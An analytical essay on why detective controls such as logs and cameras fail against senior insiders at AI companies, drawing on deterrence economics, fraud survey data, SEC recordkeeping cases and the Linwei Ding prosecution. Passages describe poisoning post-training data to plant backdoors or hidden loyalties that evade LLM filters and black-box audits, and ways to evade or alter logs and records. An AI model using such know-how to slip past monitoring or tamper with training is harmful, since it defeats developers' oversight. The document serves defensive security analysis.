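# Why logs and cameras do not stop senior insiders at AI companies, and which controls do

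## Two kinds of control and what makes an insider senior

Companies that build advanced AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, have to protect those models from outsiders and from their own staff. Staff are harder to guard against because many of them need to work with the models every day. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. Unlike a hacker, an insider starts with legitimate access to valuable things and knowledge of how the organisation guards them. Martin and Mercer add that an insider may have authority over other people. A senior insider has unusually wide access, or has authority over the staff and rules meant to check them. Executives fit that description, and so do the few engineers whose accounts can open almost everything.

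### Detective and preventive controls

A shop can protect its takings with a camera above the till, or with a safe that opens only when two people turn two different keys. The camera is a detective control, meaning it records or reveals an act while it happens or afterwards. It does not block a theft, but its recording helps if somebody watches it, recognises the thief and then acts. The safe is a preventive control, meaning it blocks an act unless set conditions hold. It stops a thief who has only one key, even if nobody is watching.

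The terms "preventive control" and "detective control" come from auditing. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office's rulebook for federal managers, distinguishes the two mainly by timing. Preventive controls aim to avoid an unwanted event, and detective controls aim to discover one and correct it in time. The value of a detective control therefore depends on the correction that follows. GAO advises managers to consider preventive controls first, because they generally make the most cost-efficient use of resources, and then detective ones. If managers cannot put a preventive control in place, which GAO expects to be rare, they should strengthen and speed up the detective ones. GAO was thinking chiefly of public money, and an agency can sometimes recover a wrong payment, but recovery is often impossible with AI models.

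Many controls both prevent and detect. GAO lists cameras beside fences and alarms as ways to "prevent or deter" intruders. A visible camera does put some thieves off, and a guard who watches the picture live can lock the door. An electronic two-key safe usually also keeps a list of its openings. In computer systems, multi-party authorization is a rule in software or hardware that a sensitive action needs the approval of two or more people. It stops a person acting alone and also records who approved what. An access log, which lists who opened which file and when, is almost purely detective unless a program reads the entries as they arrive and can cut the connection.

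So the label depends on what a device is being used to do. A rough test is to imagine that nobody reacts. If the act still succeeds, the control is detective, however forbidding it looks.

### What an insider could do with a model

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, argued in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the weights should be protected first because everything that makes a model expensive goes into producing them, including the computing power, the data and the refinements to the training method. They cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since surpassed. Running a model of that generation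 cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

A thief also needs the model's architecture, the arrangement of the network into which the weights fit. RAND's team thought the architecture much harder to keep secret than the weights, since an engineer can memorise it. The weights run to terabytes, far too much for anyone to memorise. Controls on copying have a chance of working largely because that much data takes time to move, and a company can monitor or restrict the routes by which it might leave.

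*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) says that a rogue employee or contractor might exfiltrate, misuse or maliciously modify a company's internal models. What the company can still do once it finds out depends a good deal on which of these happened.

Exfiltration means copying the weights out of the systems where the company keeps them. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo explained why the company's other defences then stop mattering. Monitoring customers' requests does not catch someone who runs the model on their own machines, and further training can remove the refusals the company trained in. The company can dismiss or sue the person responsible, but it cannot get the copy back. According to RAND's team, a leading model had already leaked irretrievably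 at least once by 2024, and perhaps twice; the press reports they cited concern a language model from Meta and one from the French company Mistral.

An insider can misuse a model secretly without copying it. The models that companies sell refuse many dangerous requests, but companies often keep "helpful-only" versions without those safeguards for staff to use in testing. Companies also use their newest models internally before making them public. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. An insider could secretly use such a model to work on a cyberattack or, in the worst case, a biological weapon. Once the company notices, it can end the use by closing the account, but it can't undo an attack already carried out or erase what anyone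 has learned.

Tampering with training changes what the model will do for everyone who uses it later. According to *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), the most likely method is to poison the training data by adding examples that teach the unwanted behaviour. Outsiders can do this to the public web pages used in the first stage of training. The later stages, which shape how the model behaves, mostly use private data, so an attacker there generally needs an insider, who can also study the company's filters and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne describe one experiment in which a language model used as the filter failed to remove the poisoned examples, even though the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. Poisoning might produce a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, or a hidden loyalty to one person or group. *Narrow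 Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that such a loyalty can get past testers who see only the model's answers.

Tampering is in principle the most reversible of these acts, because developers save snapshots of a model throughout training and can go back to a clean one and train again. Crude damage, such as random noise added to the weights, shows up as a sudden drop in performance compared with the saved snapshots. But to go back, developers must know that something is wrong and roughly when it began. Delaney and colleagues warn that sabotage may be hard to detect and may compound over time, because companies use their current models to help build the next ones. Restoring the model also doesn't undo the decisions people made, or fix the software they wrote, with the bad one.

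If detective controls depend on timely correction, they work fairly well against tampering, as long as someone finds it, and they can cut secret use short. But a record that someone reads the morning after exfiltration cannot protect the weights. It can only help the company find and punish the person who took them, and perhaps discourage others from trying.

### Access, authority and influence over the aftermath

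For security purposes, it helps to divide seniority into three powers, because a control that limits one may do nothing about the others.

The more familiar kind of control is access to systems, which means being able to read the weights, change the training data or run an unrestricted model with one's own account. It does not require rank. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cites the case of an intern who allegedly sabotaged the training of a model. Little about the case is public, but it suggests that quite junior people can do serious harm. The risk also grows with the number of people who have access. Nevo asked Rodriguez's listeners to imagine a chief executive who has 50 employees with full access to the weights and is 98% sure that each one is honest. The chance that all 50 are honest is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36%, so the chance of at least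 one leak is nearly two in three. The 98% is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that the 50 act independently. Still, it shows why some of the experts RAND's team interviewed wanted to cut the number of people with access to the low tens. Others said that such a drastic cut was unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified.

The other kind of control is authority over the people who do the monitoring. Those who read the logs, watch the camera feeds and approve requests have managers, who can reassign them, explain away an alarm in advance, or grant an exception to the rules they apply. Auditors call it management override when someone uses rank to bypass or suspend a control that works on everyone else. Banerjee and Aarne observe that senior leaders often have override authority over security controls and can justify unusual access as a business need.

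The business need is the harder of the two to guard against, because people who carry out an exception with a plausible reason do not see it as an override.

Influence over what happens after discovery means having a say in whether the company investigates a suspicious log entry, who runs the investigation, whether the board or the police hear of it, and what the penalty is. Banerjee and Aarne note that executives may influence internal reviews. Someone who expects to steer the review has less reason to fear being recorded.

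The table gives a typical mix of powers for three roles. Companies differ, and a founder who still writes code may hold all three powers.

| Post | Access to systems | Authority over the people who watch | Influence after discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer on a training team | Direct and often wide | None | Little beyond giving their own account |
| Security chief | Wide over logs, alarms and permissions; not always over the weights | Runs the team | Usually leads the technical investigation and reports upwards |
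| Chief executive | Often none in person | Over everyone, the security chief included | Large, unless the board or an outside authority takes over |

The bottom row differs from the others because a chief executive may have no account that can open the weights but can still order someone who does to copy them. Suppose the executive asks an engineer for a copy of a model on a portable drive, for a confidential evaluation by a partner. When the engineer makes the copy, the log correctly shows an authorised person doing an authorised job, and the camera shows the same person walking in at an ordinary hour. If a reviewer asks, the engineer can point to the executive's instruction. The weights have left the building even though every detective control worked.

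Seniority can also work against a wrongdoer, because an executive who acts through other people creates witnesses, who may refuse to help or tell someone. Banerjee and Aarne make a related point that junior researchers and engineers have direct access to the training systems, and their actions are less visible than an executive's. An engineer acting alone may well be harder to notice than a chief executive. The executive's advantage is that people who notice the wrongdoing feel less able to act on it.

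### The RAND scale and the problem of rank

Discussions of security at AI companies often refer to a scale from a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, which grades systems from SL1 to SL5 ("SL" for security level) by the attackers they can probably stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, including many hobbyist hackers. SL2 should stop most professionals who attack opportunistically, with moderate effort or no particular target. SL3 should stop cybercrime syndicates and is the first level that should also stop insiders. SL4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state-backed hacking groups, and SL5 should stop most of the few operations that the most capable states give top priority. The RAND team judged SL5 out of reach at the time. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) still uses the scale as a reference point and still counts insiders among the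 most significant risks for the theft of weights.

The scale sorts attackers by skill and resources, which makes sense for hackers and spies but fits a chief executive badly. The executive may be worse at hacking than any hobbyist at SL1, but doesn't need to hack anything.

Auditors' standard remedy for people who hold too much power over a process is separation of duties, which divides a task so that no one person can both carry it out and approve or record it. GAO recommends it against management override but concedes that it cannot rule override out, because two or more employees may collude. An honest second person may also cooperate, either because they believe the reason they were given or because they doubt it but want to keep their job.

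To stop a senior insider, a control must still work when that person outranks the people who run it. This applies to the two-key safe as much as to the camera, since both keyholders may report to the person who wants the safe open.

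## When the threat of being caught deters, and what fraud data show by rank

A shop assistant who expects to be fired if the camera above the till records a theft may leave the money alone. Much of the case for detective controls on insiders rests on this kind of deterrence. How strongly it works on an executive depends on the odds of punishment and on what the executive stands to gain or lose.

### Becker's calculation

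The usual starting point is a paper by the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, which first appeared in 1968, treated crime as a choice like any other. A person commits an offence if they expect more from it than from spending the same time and effort on something else. Suppose the offence brings a benefit Y, the chance of conviction is p, and the punishment costs the offender f. The offender ends up with Y − f if convicted and keeps the whole of Y otherwise, so the expected value of the offence is

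EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U is the satisfaction the person gets from a given sum. For someone indifferent to risk, this comes to Y − pf. If Y counts only what the offence brings beyond the honest alternative, the threat deters whenever pf is larger than Y. In words, the chance of punishment times its cost has to exceed the gain.

Y includes what Becker called "psychic" income as well as money, so the formula also applies to an insider who leaks a model out of conviction or takes one to gain power. Becker also allowed for the fact that some people are more willing to break the law than others. Most employees of an AI company would presumably not steal its models however low the chance of being caught, and the calculation matters for the few who might.

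Becker also did not assume that offenders know their exact odds of being caught. Their decisions depend on the odds as they see them, so a dummy camera deters people who think it is real. Senior insiders are the hardest to fool this way because they may know who reads the logs, how often, and what happened the last time somebody raised a concern.

Doubling the chance of punishment while halving its severity leaves the expected punishment, pf, unchanged, but people may not react equally to the two changes. Becker showed that offenders respond more to the chance of punishment if they like risk and more to its severity if they dislike risk. He cited statistical work on seven serious crimes in the United States, from murder to car theft, in which the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect. Applying that result to executives is a guess, but if it holds, a company gains more by making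 punishment likelier than by making it harsher.

### Four links between an act and its punishment

A detective control leads to punishment only if four steps happen. Something has to record the act, somebody has to notice the record and see that it is suspicious, somebody has to act on it by opening an investigation or telling the board, and that action has to end in a penalty. The chance of punishment, p, is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier steps have happened.

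The numbers below are illustrative. The clerk cannot alter the logs and has no influence over the people who read them. The executive can give orders verbally, justify them as business decisions and influence any review. A board may also prefer a quiet departure to a scandal.

| Link | Clerk | Executive |
|---|---|---|
| Something records the act | 0.95 | 0.7 |
| Somebody notices | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Somebody acts on it | 0.9 | 0.3 |
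| The action ends in punishment | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Chance of punishment | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Expected penalty, if punishment costs 10 | 4.6 | 0.4 |

No single link in the executive's chain is very unlikely, and the record exists in seven cases out of ten, but the product of the probabilities is about a tenth of the clerk's. If the act would bring a gain of 1, the threat deters the clerk but not the executive. If it would bring a gain of 100, the threat deters neither, and wouldn't even if punishment were certain, because the penalty is only 10. Rank therefore determines who is deterred when the gain is modest, but detection fails to deter at any rank when the gain is very large, as the value of a frontier model may well be to an insider.

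By the same arithmetic, perfect recording and perfect noticing would raise the clerk's chance of punishment to 0.81 and the executive's to 0.15. A chance of 0.15 is enough to deter the executive from taking a gain of 1, but more cameras cannot raise it further. It can rise further only if people become more willing to act and to punish.

However, the example is unfair to the theory because it gives both people the same penalty. Becker pointed out that someone who could earn more outside prison loses more from a term of a given length, and an executive also has a reputation and probably a large shareholding to lose. If the executive's penalty were 100 instead of 10, the expected penalty would be 4.2, almost the same as the clerk's. An executive with a great deal to lose may therefore be no easier to tempt into a small wrong than anyone else.

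A company or a court could try to make the threat work by raising the penalty. An encyclopedia entry on FindLaw, a legal reference site, gives the textbook method of setting a fine, which is to divide the harm by the chance of detection. If an offence does $1,000 of harm and the chance is 25%, a fine of $4,000 makes the expected fine equal to the harm. At the executive's chance of 0.042, the fine would have to be about 24 times the harm. Suppose the harm from a stolen model were only the $78 million that OpenAI spent training GPT-4, on the estimate quoted earlier. The fine would then be about $1.9 billion, which very few people could pay. Becker also noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe. A board deciding whether to ruin its own chief executive may be similarly reluctant, in which case a heavier penalty weakens the last two links.

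### When rules beforehand beat penalties afterwards

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared making people pay for the harm they cause with imposing safety rules in advance. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), he named four considerations for choosing between them: who knows more about the risk, whether the person responsible could pay for the harm in full, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each method costs to run. The case for safety rules is stronger when the person could not pay in full or might escape a lawsuit.

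A companion paper shows how. In Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a person can spend an amount x on taking care, which lowers the probability π(x) of an accident that would do harm h. Society would like the person to choose the x that minimises

x + π(x) × h

but the person has assets of only y and faces a lawsuit only with probability q, so they minimise

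x + π(x) × q × min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. Take a harm of $1 billion, a person worth $20 million, and a one-in-ten chance of a lawsuit. The expected bill if the accident happens is $2 million, a five-hundredth of the harm. If the harm grows to $10 billion the bill does not change at all, so the person has no reason to take any more care.

Shavell proved that rules do better than liability once people are unlikely enough to be sued or have little enough money to pay damages. Liability does better when people can pay, expect to be sued, and differ in ways the rule-maker cannot see, since a uniform rule will then be too strict for some and too lax for others. Between these cases it is best to use both, so that the rule sets a minimum level of care and liability leads riskier people to take more. But when the chance of being sued or the ability to pay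 is very low, liability adds nothing to the rule.

The theft of a frontier model looks like a case of low y, because the harm could exceed any individual's wealth, and low q, because a senior insider has a real chance of escaping the consequences. The fit isn't perfect, because Shavell was writing about accidents and theft is deliberate. Courts can also imprison a thief who cannot pay. That increases what the thief might lose but doesn't reduce the chance of escape, which is where rank matters most.

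Rules meant to prevent harm beforehand can be expensive to enforce. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, gave the example of putting a police officer beside every driver, which would prevent bad driving at absurd expense. But a fence around a reservoir costs less than guards posted to catch polluters. The authority also has to know which acts to forbid. Shavell observed that fire regulations require a hotel to have sprinklers, which an inspector can easily judge and check, but seldom limit how much wood it may keep in the basement.

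Staff rarely need to move a complete set of model weights outside the company's systems, so a company can block such transfers unless they are approved. Tampering with training is harder to block in advance. Researchers change training data all day, and someone outside the project may not be able to tell a harmful change from an ordinary one. Requiring several approvals for every change would slow research a great deal, so a company will probably have to rely more on records and later checks for tampering than for theft.

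A middle course is to punish the risky act without waiting for harm. In Shavell's example, an act brings the offender 50 and has a 10% chance of doing harm of 1,000. If the penalty comes only when harm occurs, it must be at least 500 to deter, and the offender must be able to pay it. If the penalty follows every time someone commits the act, 50 is enough. An AI company can similarly dismiss anyone who copies weights to an unapproved drive, whether or not the copy ever reaches a thief. Smaller penalties are then enough, but someone must notice the copying and be willing to dismiss the person who did it.

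### Discovery has to come in time

In Shavell (1993), in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, the stage at which an authority steps in is one of the main differences between kinds of enforcement. It may step in before the act, after the act, or after the harm. For a detective control the same point gives a simple condition. Apart from deterrence, detection limits the harm only if

time to discovery + time to respond < time until the harm is complete

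If the harm builds up steadily, detection prevents a share of it equal to one minus the ratio of the left side to the right. If the left side is larger, detection prevents none of it.

Fraud usually meets the condition, because it tends to go on for months. The best-known figures come from *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) of 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for. The median loss was $40,000 when the organisation discovered the fraud within six months, $100,000 when it took seven to twelve months, and $1.115 million when it took more than five years. An auditor who finds a fraud in its sixth month has therefore probably saved the employer a lot of money, even though employers rarely recover what was already taken. The organisation recovered nothing in 56% of cases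 and everything in only 15%.

Copying weights takes far less time. A two-terabyte file takes about 27 minutes to copy over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection, a speed common in data centres, so even a daily review of the logs comes far too late. A program that cuts the connection in the fifth minute meets the condition, but it counts as a preventive control. If the program instead alerts an analyst, who has to ask a manager before cutting off an executive's transfer, the copy may easily finish before anyone stops it.

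Tampering leaves more time for detection. A backdoor hidden in training data may do little harm until the company releases the model or starts relying on it internally, which could be weeks or months later. A careful search of the training logs before then can still prevent most of the damage.

### Fraud by rank

If rank weakens the links between an act and its punishment, frauds by senior people should last longer, cost more and end in lighter penalties. AI companies have not published enough insider cases to test this, but the fraud survey sorts its cases by rank.

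| | Employees | Managers | Owners and executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 41% | 41% | 16% |
| Median loss | $50,000 | $125,000 | $475,000 |
| Median time to discovery | 8 months | 14 months | 23 months |
| Loss per month | $6,300 | $8,900 | $20,700 |
| Employer fired the offender | 75% | 68% | 52% |
| No internal punishment | 2% | 2% | 12% |

All three predictions hold. The gap in losses was even wider in banking, an industry that has spent heavily on controls. Executives' frauds there had a median loss of $1.4 million, compared with $64,000 for employees' frauds. But the figure for executives is based on only about 40 cases, or 9% of the 439 in the industry.

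Slow detection explains only part of the difference in losses between executives and employees. Executives' frauds lasted 2.9 times as long as employees' and cost 3.3 times as much per month, which together made their losses about 9.5 times as large. In proportional terms, roughly half the gap reflects time, and the other half reflects the larger sums executives can sign for. Only the part due to time is evidence about detection, because an executive under the same scrutiny as a clerk would still have stolen more.

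Even the longer duration has a competing explanation, which is that senior people commit different kinds of fraud. Among cases committed by people in executive and upper management departments, 20% involved false financial statements, compared with 6% of all cases, and that kind of fraud lasts a median of 24 months whoever commits it. ACFE also counts the loss in such cases as the size of the misstatement, which can be much more than anybody took. This method therefore inflates some of the executive loss figures, though it's hard to say by how much.

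The figures on punishment are most relevant to the last link. Employers fired about half of the executives and three-quarters of the employees, and they let executives off entirely six times as often as employees. But the executive category includes owners, who can't fire themselves, and some executives not recorded as fired may have resigned or reached a settlement. And 88% of owners and executives received some internal punishment, well above the 0.5 in the worked example.

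That comparison overstates the real odds of punishment, because the survey accepted only finished investigations in which the investigator was reasonably sure who had committed the fraud. It left out suspicious payments that nobody dared to query. The 88% is the chance of some punishment after a fraud has been noticed, questioned, investigated and attributed to someone.

Internal punishment does not always lead to a court case, either. Across all ranks, victims referred 54% of cases to the police or other authorities, down from 69% in the 2008 edition. Of the referred cases, 72% ended in a conviction or a guilty plea, so about two in five of the discovered frauds appear to have led to a criminal conviction. Among victims who did not refer the case, 35% gave fear of bad publicity as a reason. The survey does not break this down by rank, but a fraud by the chief executive presumably brings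 worse publicity than one by a clerk.

### Tips, alarms and other controls

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Automated monitoring of transactions and data exposed about 3% and surveillance 2%, while 4% came to light by accident. More than half of the tips came from employees, and most of the rest from customers, suppliers and anonymous sources.

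This matters for the worked example, which followed only the route that starts with a record. A tip can skip the first link, because an engineer who hears an executive ask for a copy of a model can report it even if nothing in the logs looks odd. An executive who needs other people's help therefore runs a risk that the figure of 0.04 does not include. The size of that risk depends on where the tip goes. When whistleblowers did not use a formal channel such as a hotline, they most often told their direct supervisor (32%). Once the fraud was known, the organisation informed management in 64% of cases and the board of directors in 25%. That is sensible enough when the offender is a clerk, but when the offender is an executive, the news may reach the offender's allies first.

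Several findings suggest that detective controls help. Organisations that actively monitored and analysed their data had a median loss of $70,000, 53% lower than the $150,000 for those that did not. They also discovered frauds in nine months instead of 16. Surprise audits were associated with half the loss and half the time to discovery. Surveillance and automated monitoring exposed few frauds, but those frauds came to light after six or seven months, compared with 12 months for frauds exposed by tips.

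Monitoring finds only 3% of frauds, yet it is associated with 53% lower losses. Perhaps it deters the bigger schemes, as Becker's formula would predict. Perhaps it produces odd figures that an auditor follows up, and the survey records the auditor as the source. Or perhaps organisations that monitor their data are better run. The survey allows a rough test of that last explanation. A code of conduct was associated with a 50% lower median loss, and an employee support programme with a 36% lower one. Neither is likely to stop many thefts by itself, so much of the difference probably comes from the kind of organisation that has them. Monitoring may well help, but the 53% figure almost certainly overstates its effect.

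Among organisations with at least 100 staff, 58% monitored their data, compared with 17% of smaller ones. This could also distort the comparison of losses between organisations that monitored and those that didn't, but not by much, because median losses hardly varied with size.

Investigators named the override of existing controls as the main weakness in 20% of employees' frauds and 20% of executives'. So ordinary staff get round controls too, perhaps by borrowing a colleague's password or persuading a supervisor to approve something without checking it. The survey allowed only one main weakness per case, and for executives another 20% of answers were "poor tone at the top", which may be a milder description of much the same thing. Even so, these figures do not support the idea that override is what sets executives' frauds apart. In both groups the most common answer was that the organisation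 lacked controls in the first place.

The survey also suggests that people lower down can act as a check on those at the top. The median loss from frauds by owners was between $200,000 and $225,000 in organisations that trained their employees or managers to recognise fraud, compared with $500,000 in those that did not. Some of this difference may also arise because organisations that provide training are better run, but it is consistent with the idea that executives' frauds tend to surface because a colleague speaks up.

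All these figures cover only discovered frauds. *The Impact of Fraud at U.S. Public Companies Benchmarking Report* (2025), from the Anti-Fraud Collaboration, an American financial-reporting group, warns that known losses are an imperfect measure because offenders hide what they do and some are never caught. If executives hide their frauds better than other employees, their true share is higher than 16%. Even 16% is far more than their share of a typical workforce. Weak deterrence could explain the difference, but greater opportunity could explain it equally well.

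ACFE also asked each investigator to describe only the largest fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Small frauds are therefore scarce in the data, and the typical loss at every rank is probably lower than the survey suggests. The pattern by rank is weaker in some places. In sub-Saharan Africa, which supplied about a fifth of the cases, the median losses for all three ranks were between $78,000 and $135,000.

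The data support the claim that frauds by senior people last longer and are punished less severely. They do not show how much of this happens because rank weakens the controls. Fraud is also a case where late detection still helps, because the employer can stop the next payment.

### What records do well

Even when a record comes too late to prevent a loss, it can show who was responsible, which protects innocent people as well as exposing guilty ones. If 50 employees can open the weights and a copy turns up elsewhere, a reliable log may clear 49 of them. Shavell explained the success of ordinary accident law partly by the fact that the victim of a car crash usually knows who the other driver was and can sue at little cost. Without attribution, the chance of punishment is close to zero at every rank. Even with a log, an executive who gave a spoken order may escape, because the log will identify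 the engineer who carried it out.

Records also help with repair. After tampering, engineers can use a log of changes to the training data to find the last clean version of the model. The log can also help them find the weakness that let the offender in. Four in five of the organisations in the fraud survey changed their controls after the fraud, most often by strengthening management review.

Records deter people who have much to lose and little to gain. An engineer who is curious about a colleague's restricted project, or wants to run an unrestricted model for a private task, would risk a well-paid career for very little. Even a modest chance of punishment should be enough to deter them, and the same goes for an executive tempted by something equally small. The threat is weaker for anyone who has already decided to leave. An insider with a job waiting at a rival, or a flight booked to a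 country that will not extradite them, loses almost nothing by being dismissed, so the punishment f in Becker's formula falls towards zero however good the record is.

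## Making the record: what logs and cameras miss and who can alter them

The worked example used 0.7 as the chance that something records the executive's act, but that number was a guess. Court papers and regulators' orders give a better idea of how records can go unmade or disappear later, and who can cause that.

### From an event to a stored entry

Suppose an engineer copies a file of model weights to another machine. A reviewer can read about it months later only if the copying happened where a program could observe it and the program wrote an entry, which usually gives the time, account, file and action. The program then has to send the entry to storage, preferably on a different machine, because anyone who fully controls the machine where the copying took place can usually change the files on it. The storage has to keep the entry until the reviewer needs it. A camera depends on the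 same steps. It has to point at the right door, produce a picture clear enough to identify a face, and send it to a recorder that does not overwrite it too soon.

Different people can interfere at each step. The table describes a typical company.

| Step | The person under observation | An administrator | An executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | Can act where no sensor reaches | Can leave a system outside the monitoring | Can give an order in person, or exempt a project |
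| A program writes an entry | Can act through someone else's account or badge | Can switch the program off or narrow what it records | Can refuse to pay for it |
| The entry travels to storage | Usually nothing | Can interrupt the transfer | Can have the entries sent to a team that reports to them |
| Storage keeps it | Usually nothing | Can change or delete it | Can shorten the time the company keeps it |

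An administrator interferes with records by technical means, which may leave traces of their own. An executive can do it through decisions that look like ordinary management, such as cutting the storage period from two years to 90 days. That change saves money, and the person who proposes it may have no other motive.

Even well-run companies record only part of what happens. According to *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment of a former Google engineer, Google had cameras on most of its building entrances and a system that monitored and logged "certain data transfers". Recording everything would cost more and give reviewers too many entries to check, so someone has to decide what to leave out.

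### Business on personal phones

An insider who acts entirely outside the company's systems leaves no record there to alter or delete. US securities rules require brokerage firms to keep their staff's written messages about the business so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. In December 2021, the brokerage arm of JPMorgan Chase agreed to pay $125 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, for failing to keep such messages.

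According to the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures and Agrees to Pay $125 Million* (2021), employees often discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email from at least January 2018 to November 2020, and the firm kept none of these messages. Employees did not hide the practice inside the firm, and it extended to managing directors and other senior supervisors, whom the SEC called "the very people responsible for implementing and ensuring compliance". When investigators demanded documents in other cases, the firm frequently did not search its employees' own devices, so the SEC received some evidence late and some not at all.

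JPMorgan was one of many such cases. In September 2022 the SEC (2022) announced settlements with 16 more firms for a total of more than $1.1 billion. Eight of them, including Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley, each agreed to pay $125 million, in some cases jointly with affiliates. Investigators had asked for messages from the personal devices of a sample of staff and found violations at every firm, including by "supervisors and senior executives". The Commodity Futures Trading Commission imposed another $710 million in penalties at the same time, according to *SEC And CFTC Orders Concerning Electronic Communications*, a summary by the law firm Shearman. The SEC's campaign eventually produced more than 90 cases and $2.2 billion in penalties, according to Nicholson's *SIFMA Urges SEC to Modernize Off-Channel Communications Rules*. The last announcement came in January 2025.

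The campaign's critics include the SEC's present chairman, Paul Atkins. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Chief Texting Crackdown Went Too Far* (2025) reported that in October 2025 he called the agency's handling of it "not the way a regulator should act" and wanted the agency to treat innocent conduct differently from genuine harm. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the agency had planned two proposals for October 2026 to revise its recordkeeping rules.

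Given Atkins's distinction, the cases are poor evidence that senior bankers were covering up crimes. The SEC penalised firms for not keeping messages, and did not need to show that the messages concealed anything. Most of them were probably about ordinary business, from people who found WhatsApp convenient. The SEC did allege concealment in a contested case against the brokerage Arete. *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that the court dismissed the theory that two representatives had committed fraud by hiding their conduct this way, but let the recordkeeping charges go ahead.

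They are much better evidence about records. If senior people in a closely regulated industry kept years of conversations off the record merely because it was easier, someone doing the same to hide something would hardly have stood out. A junior banker whose boss texted about a deal also had little reason to believe the firm took its rule seriously.

The penalties in both SEC announcements fell on the firms. Whether a managing director lost anything personally depended on the firm's own discipline. A $125 million fine on the employer could leave the individual's punishment, which Becker calls f, close to zero.

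An executive who asks an engineer for a copy of a model could use the same gap. A request by text message leaves a copy on both phones, and the SEC's investigators recovered some messages that way. If the request is spoken, the only evidence is what the engineer and the executive each say about it.

### Genuine entries that mislead

Linwei Ding's copying passed through the systems of his employer, Google, whose logs preserved evidence of it. Google still took more than 19 months to find the copying.

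Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for the data centres that train large AI models. Google described him as a junior employee, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets while working with Chinese* (2024). Prosecutors said that he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 21, 2022 and May 2, 2023. They raised the figure to more than 1,000 in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*, and the trial evidence covered more than 2,000 pages. The files described Google's chips and data-centre software and, as far as the charges show, did not include model weights. Ding changed the form of the material before uploading it, which the Department of Justice said helped him evade immediate detection.

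In early December 2023 Google noticed that Ding had uploaded more files, this time to a different personal account. He told an investigator that he had uploaded them as evidence of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had destroyed all his copies. He did not mention the earlier uploads. Around December 29 Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up. Google searched the history of his network activity only after that, and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023.

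The search succeeded because Google still had the old log entries. By then the first upload was 19 months old and the last was nearly eight months old. If Google had deleted its logs after six months, the search would have found none of the uploads from that period. If it had deleted them after a year, the search would have missed the first seven months of copying.

Google's investigators also watched footage from the entrance to Ding's building. According to the indictment, quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*, the footage showed another employee scanning Ding's badge on December 4, 6 and 8, 2023, while Ding was in China. The colleague told Google that Ding had asked for this to make it look as though he was at work. The scans concealed where he was but not the main copying, which had ended seven months earlier. On December 8, Ding also assured the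 investigator that he did not intend to leave.

The badge reader correctly recorded that Ding's badge had opened the door, but it could not record who was holding the badge. The camera footage showed who was, and the trick was exposed once somebody compared the two records. Google also routinely compared badge entries with the locations from which employees logged in to its network. Such comparisons make deception harder because a person who falsifies one record has to make the others match. They work best when different people control the records, since an administrator who runs both the badge system and the cameras could falsify both.

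A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding had known or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade-secret convictions stood, each carrying a maximum of ten years in prison. On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding has appealed.

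A Chinese company had offered Ding about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares, so the restitution comes to roughly 13 months of that salary. He lost more than that, since he also has a criminal record and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Ding had no authority over Google's logs or its investigators, and all four links between act and punishment eventually held. Even so, more than four years passed between his first upload and his sentence, which was for less than a year.

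### An administrator who deleted the logs

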